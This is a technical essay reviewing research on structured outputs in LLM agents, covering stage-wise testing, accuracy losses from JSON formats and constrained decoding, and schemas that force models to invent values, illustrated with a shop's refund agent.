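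The zero is partly due to the test's design. Each faulty run had a twin in which the same error entered at a different step, and the twins looked identical once the decisions were hidden, so no method could have been right more than half the time. In one set of identical twins, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time despite the ambiguity, compared with 12.5% of the time for Claude Opus 5. The synthetic faults were also easier to locate than real ones. The same five models found the right step in only 10–24% of natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection.

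These results support saving the contents of every `Decision` instead of just a time and a status. They don't show that a judge finds faults more easily in a typed object than in a paragraph with the same content, because none of the experiments compares the two.

Typed objects may help more when a developer tests a suspicion by changing an intermediate state. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, which edits such a state and reruns the agent to see whether the failure disappears. Replacing 36 with 26 in one field is a cleaner edit than rewriting a paragraph. However, rerunning may help only modestly. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun the agents, its step-level accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

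### Objections to testing by stage

An agent can fail even when each of its stages passes its own test. In the neuroscience pipeline, agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 solved the statistical comparison when they received it as a separate task, but no agent passed it as the last part of the whole pipeline. Similarly, several models can each stay within their own time limit while the whole agent exceeds its limit. Stage tests therefore can't replace a test of the whole agent, but they are useful alongside one. When a stage passes alone but fails in the pipeline, the developer knows to check its inputs.

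Those inputs are usually messier than the references. Staff write a tidy `Request` for every test case, while the real reading stage may leave out an order number or guess a date. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) deals with this by testing each stage of a chemistry planner on correct inputs, then running the stages together on the model's own outputs. The shop could do the same with 200 of the reading stage's outputs. Staff would have to relabel these, because the right response to a missing order number may be to escalate.

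Improving a stage's score can also make the final result worse. Suppose the test counts a blank `days_since_delivery` as an error, so a developer tunes the reading stage to leave fewer blanks. The score rises, but the agent now uses guessed dates to approve claims that it would previously have sent to staff. Something similar may have happened in *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*. The agent with a typed prompt sent 3 calls that broke the schema, against 15 for the other agent, yet it completed fewer tasks, though that difference was only 8 runs out of 78 and could be chance.

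*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) simplifies the search for the best model for each part by assuming that better parts always make a better whole. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, give a reason to doubt this assumption. They scored 15 models on seven operations, such as planning and tracking the state of a task, in simulated bank customer service. Using these scores to predict a model's overall success reduced squared prediction error by 70%, compared with 38% for general benchmarks.

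Guo and colleagues then restored saved points in individual runs and repaired or damaged one piece of content. In most groups of cases, the average final score didn't change. In one case, they corrected the text of a plan, but the agent still submitted the same call. A stage's score can therefore predict success even when improving that stage would do little for the final result. A practical safeguard is to accept a change only if the whole agent does at least as well as before on a separate set of complete cases.

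Many agents have no fixed stages, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A coding agent may plan, edit and run tests in any order for hours, so it has no separate decision stage to isolate. Developers can still score an operation whenever it occurs, as Guo and colleagues did, or restore a saved point and test what the agent does next. But the later steps can differ between runs, so developers need many repeats to detect a small effect.

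Fixed stages don't guarantee that each one can be tested separately, either. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a pipeline of eight agents, but the pipeline's logs gave evidence about only three of them individually. The paper acknowledges that a pipeline "resists clean decomposition" when its stages behave randomly and its developers tune them together for a subjective result.

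## Does requiring structure make a model reason worse?

A stage may do well on its tests when it answers in free text and worse when it has to fill in a schema. The size of the drop depends on what else changes between the two tests, since a format requirement can alter the prompt, the reasoning the model writes, the tokens it is allowed to generate and the way a program scores the reply. Much of the disagreement about this drop comes from experiments that changed different combinations of these factors.

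### The dispute of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared free text with formats such as JSON and XML on reasoning tasks, including grade-school mathematics and joining the last letters of several names. The schemas were deliberately simple, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Models did worse when they had to follow a format, and generally worse still when the requirements were stricter. One reason was that a model could write its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

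*Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal published the same year by dottxt, argued that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained output was unfair. dottxt makes constrained-decoding software, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but its objection was reasonable. If the structured test also uses a different prompt, a lower score doesn't show that the structure caused the loss.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

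In 2026, Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing, with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as the formats. The models answered in free text, then with a prompt that asked for the format, and then with the same kind of prompt plus constrained decoding. The reasoning field came before the answer field.

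For the six open-weight models, this gave 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of them. In 36 of those, the change appeared when the prompt only asked for the format, and in the other 3 it appeared only when the decoder enforced the format. On average, the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the decoder lowered it by 1.6.

Some losses are larger than the decoder's average share suggests. On mathematics, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points when prompted to use JSON and 12.7 when the decoder enforced it. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 and 22.8 points under the same two conditions.

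Asking for a format in the prompt probably lowers accuracy because models write less when they have to use one. Structured replies were shorter than free-text replies to the same question 71% of the time, and answers changed most often where the length had changed most. About a quarter of the answers that were right in free text became wrong in the required format, with or without enforcement. Overall accuracy fell by only 4 to 6 points, so many wrong answers must also have become right.

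No format was consistently the worst. *Lost in Formatting* (Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, 2026) found the same for models fine-tuned to extract information from text. In some of its roughly 280 experiments, changing only the output format moved the score by over 40%. A developer whose scores drop with one format therefore has reason to try another before giving up on structure.

In the study by Lee and colleagues, three of the four closed models scored higher in JSON than in free text. Averaged over the three reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 1.5 to 5 points, whether or not the decoder enforced the format. Most of the larger gains came from the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have helped the models work through the clues. The fourth model, the older GPT-5-nano, lost about 6 points when it was only asked for JSON and 3 when the decoder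 enforced it.

Closed models can still fail badly on a less familiar format. When the decoder enforced XML on mathematics problems, GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%, while GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt. GPT-5.4-nano, the newer model, often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It did not have this problem with JSON.

### Hard problems, long schemas and short limits

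The schemas in that study were short, and the closed models may have found the problems fairly easy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a much longer JSON schema, with fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, each step with its verification, and the final answer. As a control, Fan also asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. These are the accuracies on 100 hard competition problems, averaged over three runs:

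| Model | Free text | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On grade-school problems, by contrast, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points. Fan concludes that structure is harmful only when the problem already uses most of a model's capacity.

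Most of Haiku's loss came from truncation, though. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, and with the long schema 49% of Haiku's replies hit that limit. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, only 2% did, and accuracy rose to 84.0%. Truncation therefore accounts for about 31 of the 36 points, leaving a gap of 4.7. Some of that gap may come from the detailed instructions, since they lowered Haiku's score even when it replied in prose.

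GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for Fan's explanation. None of its replies hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%.

Haiku's score also fell as the schema got longer. With one reasoning field before the answer, it scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-text score of 86.0% in the same batch. It scored 86.0% with a medium schema and 55.3% with the long one. Lee and colleagues used a short schema, which explains why they found no drop in Haiku's performance.

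Sonnet's score with the long schema fell from 93% in the original batch to 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test, so the result in the table is less certain than it looks. Its scores in the other conditions stayed about the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. Even if that is right, a developer using the service at that point would have lost about 30 points by choosing the long schema.

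Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Opus scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.092). On graduate science questions, it scored 4.0 points lower in JSON, also not a significant difference. Pooling the two tests gives a significant result, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the data. A small drop in Opus's accuracy from requiring JSON is plausible but unproven.

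Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found even less of an effect. Simple averages showed gains, losses and ties for GPT-4o across eight reasoning tasks. The researchers then used causal inference to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions, and found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the instructions were also involved. This fits Fan's results for GPT-4o, which gained 2 points from JSON on easy mathematics and lost 12 on hard problems, because a set of mostly manageable tasks would show little effect.

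### What masking cannot do

As mentioned earlier, Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't make a permitted right answer less likely. Suppose the model has a prompt `x`, has already written its reasoning `R`, and is about to write the answer. Let `Y*` be the right answer, written in a form that the schema allows. With `Z_t` again standing for the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step, the proof is short:

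```
P_masked(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_T)

Each Z_t is greater than 0 and at most 1, so
P_masked(Y* | x, R) ≥ P(Y* | x, R)
```

Dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't make the result smaller, so expected accuracy can't fall. It rises if the mask removes any token the model might have written along the path to the right answer. The same holds for greedy decoding. If the mask allows the model's most likely token at every step, the answer doesn't change.

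The theorem compares two decoders with the same prompt `x`, so it doesn't cover the loss that comes from asking for JSON. That request changes `x`, and the model may write shorter or worse reasoning as a result.

It also assumes that the reasoning is finished. If the mask applies while the model is still reasoning, it can change `R`. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint can then help or hurt, depending on which lines of reasoning it removes. They forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which generally helped but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME 2026 by 6.6 points.

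The theorem's last condition is that a right answer in the wrong form is scored as wrong, but many experiments don't score this way. An invented example shows that this makes a large difference. A prompt asks for a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field. Without a mask, the model ignores the request in 60% of replies, reasons at length in prose and is right 90% of the time. In the other 40%, it writes a valid object and is right half the time. With the mask, it always writes a valid object and is right half the time.

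| Scoring rule | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a right answer in any form | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% | 50% |
| Require a valid object | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 50% |

The mask lowers the score by 24 points under the first rule and raises it by 30 under the second, although the replies are the same. The second rule suits a stage whose output goes straight to code, because the code can't use a right answer it can't parse. The first rule is better for testing whether the mask makes the model reason worse.

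The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues agree with the theorem where its conditions hold. In one experiment, models reasoned freely about the last-letter task, and a second model then extracted the answer. Constraining the extracted answer to four letters, with the same prompt and reasoning, raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points for each of the six models they report.

### A 25-point loss from enforcement

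Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues about where the tax comes from. Three models answered 200 grade-school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K, with five random seeds and their thinking mode off:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
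| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them. Enforcing JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. The result for gpt-oss-20b under enforcement is noisy.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models reasoned after receiving the format instructions, and the mask could have changed what they wrote. Without the mask, Llama may have worked through the problem in prose and put the answer in JSON at the end. Enforcing the format from the first token would have prevented that. Truncation is another possible explanation. An early version of the same experiment showed a 27-point drop for Qwen3-8B, which Verma traced to long reasoning that ran out of tokens.

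A second experiment supports the idea that scoring and room to reason explain much of the difference. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* also blames the decoder, after testing six models on 500 competition mathematics problems. Asking for the structure cost at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it took the total loss to between 10 and 31 points. But the same paper also reports scores that require a valid object, for what appears to be the same prompt:

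| Model | Requested, any form accepted | Requested, valid object required | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

If a reply must have valid form to count as a success, enforcing that form changes almost nothing, as we would expect from the theorem. The large losses appear only when unenforced replies get credit for right answers in the wrong form.

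Some of those losses may not come from reasoning errors. Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.8% when it first wrote a free draft and then turned it into the required object, compared with 71.4% in free text with no mention of a structure. Copying an answer shouldn't lower the score by 19 points, so the scorer or the schema may have rejected answers that were mathematically right. Lee and colleagues had this problem on the same benchmark. Their automatic scorer kept missing correct answers inside format markup, and the measured loss shrank when they replaced it with an LLM judge.

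On GSM8K, the benchmark that Verma used, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* found that enforcement raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.8% to 80.9%, with a valid object required. Since the same model can gain 4 points or lose 25 on the same kind of problem, a general inability to reason under a mask is an unlikely explanation for the 25-point loss. The schema, the prompt and the scoring rule are more likely causes, but we can't tell which from Verma's accuracies alone. Rerunning the test with both scoring rules and a count of truncated replies would probably settle it.

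Verma tested Llama-3.1-8B on simple function calls, and it chose the right function and arguments 55.5% of the time both with and without an enforced schema. All its calls were already valid without the schema, so enforcement had little to correct. Qwen3-8B's calls were valid only 84.5% of the time without the schema, and enforcing it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%.

### Very small models

The reported losses are often larger in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short arithmetic, logic and object-tracking tasks. It compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that had only an answer field. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

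The size of the drop depends on scoring here too. When only answers that a program could use were counted, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, which is within the margin of error. Both Qwen models lost accuracy by either measure, but SmolLM2-1.7B gained because the JSON it wrote without enforcement was so poor.

Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned a request into an object with a title, date, time, duration, attendee and topic. The model got 91.5% of the objects right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the structure was enforced, though every object was valid in both tests. In one error, it scheduled a requested 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes.

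The mask alone can't explain this result. If every unenforced object fitted the schema, the mask would not have blocked any of them, and by the theorem the score should have stayed at 91.5% or risen. Something else must have differed, perhaps the wording of the prompt, or a field order or spacing that the decoder required and the validator did not. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the duration was wrong, which suggests a specific fault more than a general loss of reasoning. The fault would still have put real meetings in the calendar at the wrong length, so a developer should run the enforced version before trusting scores from the unenforced one.

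### Schemas with no room for reasoning

A schema that allows only an answer can limit even a very capable model. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves this for schemas with a finite number of possible outputs.

Their argument starts from the fact that an LLM has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of computing steps in sequence before each token. Suppose the input lists the one-way streets in a town, and the model must say whether a driver can get from one address to another. If the model may output only 0 or 1, it must answer in a single token. Earlier work had shown that shallow circuits of a type called TC⁰ can reproduce anything a model computes for one token. Most complexity theorists believe such circuits can't solve the street problem for towns of every size, because a route may require too many steps in a row.

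If the model may write down intermediate steps, each token gives it another round of computation. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any procedure that finishes in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps, some model can carry it out while following a grammar of this form:

```
output → reasoning answer
```

The answer must still fit the original schema, so the added rule costs nothing in validity.

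The theorem covers schemas like the refund agent's `Assessment`, which allows only 40 different objects, but not schemas with an unlimited free-text field. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for those. The theorem also concerns what is possible as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that a model will fail to compare 36 days with 30, or establish how much accuracy any real model will lose.

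Requiring a model to return only an answer in JSON can greatly lower its score. GPT-4o scored 17.0% on Fan's hard mathematics problems with this schema, and 58.7% when the JSON also had a reasoning field. Sonnet's and Haiku's scores did not drop with the answer-only schema, but Fan didn't use constrained decoding, so the two models may have reasoned in text before writing the JSON.

### Reason first, format later

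The remedy is to let the model reason in free text before it writes the typed object, which developers can do in several ways.

An agent can make two model calls, one to get an answer in free text with no mention of a format and a second to turn that answer into an object. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with a single formatted reply and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Using two calls roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait longer.

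A single call can have the model reason first and then produce the object. In Fan's tests, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%. Its free-text score was 89.0%, so the change recovered about 80% of the loss. GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, recovering 87%. GPT-4o scored higher than it had in free text, perhaps because the two-part prompt was better overall. Haiku's gain includes recovery from truncation, so a higher token limit might have achieved much the same.

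CRANE switches constrained decoding on and off within a single reply. The model writes freely until it produces a marker such as `<<`, and then the decoder enforces the grammar until the closing `>>`. On mathematics problems with variables in place of numbers, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ scored 38% with the grammar enforced throughout, 43% with free reasoning and no grammar, and 46% with CRANE. CRANE needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it can't be used with many closed models. A similar method that Nguyen and colleagues tested added fewer than 15 tokens per reply.

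Forcing a tool call can also prevent a model from reasoning before it answers. When Fan required GPT-4o-mini to answer hard mathematics problems through a function call, the model wrote only the call's arguments and scored 10%. It scored 59% when it could reason in one turn and make the call in the next. A developer who sets an API to require a tool call may remove the reasoning without noticing.

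The easiest option is to put a free-text reasoning field at the start of the object. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that combines LLMs with logic tools, and its schema starts every goal, derivation and verdict with such a field. Before the logic tools were applied, the system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary free-text reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Only 34 of 4,085 replies needed a second attempt because of their form. The reasoning field must be required, or with some providers the model will write it after the verdict.

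### Models that think before they answer

Many recent models reason at length before their visible reply, so they separate reasoning from formatting without the developer's help. Lee and colleagues found that turning on this thinking mode nearly eliminated the accuracy loss from format requirements on reasoning tasks. But it was less reliable than using two calls, and it significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of 72 comparisons. Fan found that Opus 4.7's score on AIME with JSON output rose from 91.0% to 94.7% with extended thinking, and Yuan and colleagues found that format changes affected OpenAI's reasoning model o3 less than GPT-4o.

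A model that reasons before answering can reach its token limit before it gives an answer. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of how LLMs make environmental decisions, at first capped replies so tightly that about 95% of those from two reasoning models contained no usable choice, because the models had spent their tokens on reasoning. The study then let each model finish and used a second, schema-constrained call to extract its choice. This raised the share of usable replies to at least 96% for every affected model.

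Nobody seems to have published a test of the format tax on the leading models of late 2026. The closest is *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), which includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. It compares prose and structured replies to prompts with many acceptable answers, such as naming a tree. Structured answers were somewhat more predictable on average, but only six of the 44 models showed a significant change individually. Formatting can therefore still affect what some models choose, but the study doesn't show whether it affects reasoning, because the prompts have no single right answer.

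Judging from the older results, a current model with thinking switched on, a short schema and a generous token limit should lose little accuracy on most tasks. The refund decision is much easier than AIME, so the shop can probably ignore the loss. The shop can check this by running its 200 test claims in both formats, with the same instructions, and counting the replies that hit the token limit.

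### The price for inspection

Letting the model reason before it fills in a typed object makes its decisions harder to inspect, because the reasoning is in free text and the object records only the result. If the refund agent reasons for 400 words and then writes `"action": "deny"`, a query can find the denial, but an inspector has to read the 400 words to find the consideration that led to it.

The prose and the object may also differ. In the two-call tests by Lee and colleagues, five of the six open-weight models scored 1 to 8 points higher on science questions after the second call than in the original free text. Copying the answers couldn't have raised the scores, so the second call probably changed some of them. Those changes helped on the benchmark, but an inspector who read the first reply could see a different decision from the one the agent acted on. The shop should save both and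 have a program or a reviewer compare them on a sample of cases.

If the free text stays inside one stage, developers can still test the next stage on typed objects alone. The shop can also limit how much of the decision the model makes in prose. The model may need to reason freely about whether a photograph shows a cracked jug, but code can handle the rest. The inspector then has to read the prose only to check the model's judgment of the photograph.

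## What is lost when the facts do not fit the schema?

A model can reason correctly and still reach a conclusion that the schema has no field for. This loss is separate from the format tax, and longer reasoning doesn't reduce it.

### A claim that is partly valid

Suppose the shop starts out with a simpler schema for decisions:

```
Decision { action: approve | deny,
           clause_id: text }
```

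If `action` is "approve", the last stage refunds whatever amount the customer asked for.

A customer bought a $64 blender and a $20 spare jug in one order. The jug arrived cracked. The customer also wants to return the blender, which works but is too noisy, and asks for $84. The shop doesn't take back used goods unless they are faulty, so the deciding stage calculates that the shop owes $20. Approving the claim would pay $64 too much, and denying it would pay $20 too little. The stage writes "deny" and cites the clause on used goods.

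The last stage receives only this object, which does not show that the shop owes $20 for the jug. It therefore rejects the whole claim, and the customer gets a message about used goods.

An inspector would find nothing wrong with the record, because the action agrees with the clause. A search for denied claims returns it among hundreds that deserved denial, and no query can count the partly valid ones. Changing `action` to "approve" only replaces one wrong payment with another. Testing the stage separately doesn't reveal the problem either, because the staff who write the reference `Decision` must choose between the same two values. They would probably choose "deny" too, and the stage would pass.

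The refund agent's original `Decision` handles this claim better, since the stage can approve an `amount` of 20 or escalate. But it holds only one `clause_id`, so the record could show why the shop paid for the jug or why it refused the blender, but not both.

### Choosing when no option is right

Models often pick a wrong option even when they are allowed to decline. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told nine models to write "ABSTAIN" if none of the remaining options was valid, and warned them that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. The models still picked a wrong option between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%.

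Lack of knowledge explains little of this. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option in 10.2% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%, on questions that the same model had answered correctly every time before the deletion. A few of the remaining options may have been defensible, although Kim and Jung filtered the questions to avoid this.

The wording of the prompt mattered much more than the size of the penalty. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it could solve when the prompt included only the penalty, and on 9.1% when it also included a warning that there might be no valid option. The shop can easily add that warning, but it will help only if the schema has a value the model can use when no option is valid.

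With the jug and the blender, each value is partly right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem with ratings in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A person asked whether a comment is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. If they have to pick one, the record looks the same as a confident answer. The researchers had five commercial LLMs rate comments for toxicity, then compared the ratings with people's to choose the best model. With the usual method, which relies on forced choices, they selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. Forced choices can therefore mislead a developer who later uses the records to choose a model.

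### Required fields with no information to fill them

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models social-media posts that showed how many replies they had received but none of the text, and asked how people were reacting. The honest answer was that nobody could tell. The models answered in free text, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in JSON that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a sample reaction. The table shows how often they made up a reaction:

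| Model | Free text | JSON with "insufficient evidence" | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the schema most clearly. Its prose answers nearly always stated that it had no replies to work from, but it invented a reaction every time the schema required one. Telling it not to infer sentiment made no difference in ten trials.

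Usman concludes that the schema itself causes models to invent reactions, but the other rows support this much less. Sonnet and most of the open-weight models also invented reactions in free text, so the schema could hardly make them worse. Haiku did better with required fields because in all 40 trials it refused to write the object. It could refuse because the prompt only asked for JSON, whereas constrained decoding would normally block a refusal in prose.

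A second test used 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's sentiment on all 20, with values such as "frustrated". The schema also required a quotation from the customer, but GPT-5.5 never invented one and wrote "no quote available" instead. The quotation field accepted free text, so it had room for this disclaimer, while the sentiment had to come from a fixed list of values. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose. Opus returned a JSON object of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The shop's parser would reject that object, but a developer could add code to recognize it. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every required field correctly.

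Some developers tell the model to fill required fields even when the information is missing. The extraction prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for getting structured data out of images, tells the model what to write in a required field that it can't fill and that has no default in the schema. It should write `#` in a text field and the first allowed value in a field with a fixed list. In the shop's `Request`, the first value for `reason` is `damaged`, so every customer who gave no reason would appear to have received damaged goods. A search for `#` would find the missing text, but no search could separate the false `damaged` values from the true ones.

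### Passing on conclusions without the doubt or the facts

Two claims can produce identical `Decision` objects even if the model was sure about one and almost undecided about the other. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* how an uncertain decision becomes a well-formed object that later stages treat as more certain than it was. The second model was less overconfident when they gave it a signal of the first model's uncertainty, and this held for every model they tested.

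One remedy is to add a confidence field. In *Scriptorium* (2026), a search platform for digital libraries, a model assigns each request to an agent and gives a confidence score. If the score is below 0.7, the system asks the user a question instead of guessing. Shi and colleagues object that a single number can't show where the doubt comes from. In the shop, a score of 0.6 might mean that the delivery date is missing, which the courier could supply, or that two policy clauses conflict, which staff would have to resolve. Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal state instead. This might preserve more information about the doubt, but an inspector couldn't read it, so the shop would lose one of its main reasons for using typed objects.

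A report can also be perfectly accurate and still useless to the next stage. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of a customer who orders a connector. One agent knows which of two types the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each type is equally likely, and each agent may report only its probability that the two match:

```
P(match | ordered A) = P(arrived A) = 1/2
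P(match | ordered B) = P(arrived B) = 1/2
```

The first agent reports 50% whichever type the customer ordered, and the second reports 50% whichever type arrived. Combining the reports still gives 50%, although the agents could settle the question by sharing the two facts. The reports lose one bit, which is all the information in the answer.

Chu and Shen then tested three open-weight models on orders that also specified capacity and temperature. The predictions were right in 44 of 60 cases when the agents sent only probabilities and a formula combined them, and in all 60 when a fixed rule forwarded the specifications to a model. Two of the three models had reported their probabilities exactly, so their errors came from the format. Probabilities were enough in a different task, where three sensors gave independent readings of one machine.

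These results favor fields that hold facts over fields that hold conclusions. They don't favor prose over typed objects, since the successful messages were coded facts such as `E017=1`. In the shop, one stage should pass on what the customer ordered, another should pass on what arrived, and a stage that sees both should decide whether to write `wrong_item`.

### Would prose do better?

In some experiments, models choose tools more accurately when they answer in plain language instead of JSON. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) compared ordinary JSON tool calls with a prompt that had the model think briefly and then write YES or NO beside the name of every tool. Across 6,400 trials with ten models, in customer service and mental health support, the models chose exactly the right tools 87.5% of the time with the YES/NO prompt and 69.1% with JSON.

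*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models and found a similar gap, with scores of 62.3% for the list and 47.4% for JSON. Failed calls account for much of the gap. The JSON version produced 755 errors, 627 of them from two models, one of which had no built-in support for tool calls. Without those two models, the list's advantage falls from 14.9 points to about 9. GPT-5 did almost equally well both ways, with 81.9% and 80.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 12 points higher with the list in the original study, but scored 34 points lower with it in this one, though on partial data.

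Neither study shows that prose conveys more than a typed object. A list of tools marked YES or NO is itself a simple structured output that code parses with a fixed pattern. The list format also makes the model consider every tool and reason before it answers, and reasoning first helps in JSON too. The tools took no arguments, so the JSON calls had no details to leave out.

A format can also be more expressive than JSON without being prose. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared JSON calls with Python scripts, written by models, that called typed functions. The scripts were 18.8 points more accurate on tasks that needed at least 12 calls in sequence, but had no such advantage on short sequences. The paper attributes the gap to the extra model turn that JSON needs for every call. However, a script is harder for an inspector to check than a list of arguments.

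Prose also loses information. Li and Wang's bank agents dropped facts from their written summaries. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that some loss is unavoidable, because a model's internal state contains more than its words can express and different states can produce the same sentence. The paper doesn't test this, and the argument applies at least as strongly to an object with four fields.

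An agent can use more than one format. Routed Graph Handoff, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2026, uses a router to choose between a typed dependency graph and prose each time one agent delegates work to another. A similar router in the shop could send ordinary claims as objects and the claim for the jug and the blender as prose. It would first have to recognize that the claim doesn't fit the schema, and the models in Kim and Jung's test often failed at a similar task. The inspector's statistics would also leave out the unusual claims, which are probably the ones most worth checking.

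### What each repair costs

The easiest fix is to add "unknown" to a list of values. In Usman's test, this worked almost perfectly for GPT-5.5 and Opus, but most of the other models kept inventing answers. With constrained decoding, five open-weight models could choose "insufficient evidence" as the sentiment, but none did in 203 trials.

Models can also choose an "Unknown" option too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that had definite answers. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had almost the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to questions that already had four options changed little.

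Ling and colleagues say that the models could have answered these questions. When they took the option away and asked again, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, though. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the share it knew is:

```
known + (1 − known) / 2 = 0.66
known = 0.32
```

By this estimate, about two-thirds of the "Unknown" answers were reasonable. The shop also chooses between two options, approving and denying, so adding "unknown" would probably send some easy claims to staff. The shop should count those claims before deciding whether the option is worthwhile.

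"Unknown" is easy to search for but hard to interpret, because the customer may not have given a reason or the model may have missed it. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset that an LLM extracted from articles about a metal-coating process, has the same ambiguity in its missing fields. "Other" means the customer gave a reason that isn't on the list. The shop therefore needs both values, and its test claims should include some for which "unknown" is the right answer. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark published in February, counts inventing a value and overlooking one as different errors. Another benchmark named *ExtractBench* (2026), published in July, gives credit for correctly leaving a field empty, without which a stage would lose nothing by always guessing.

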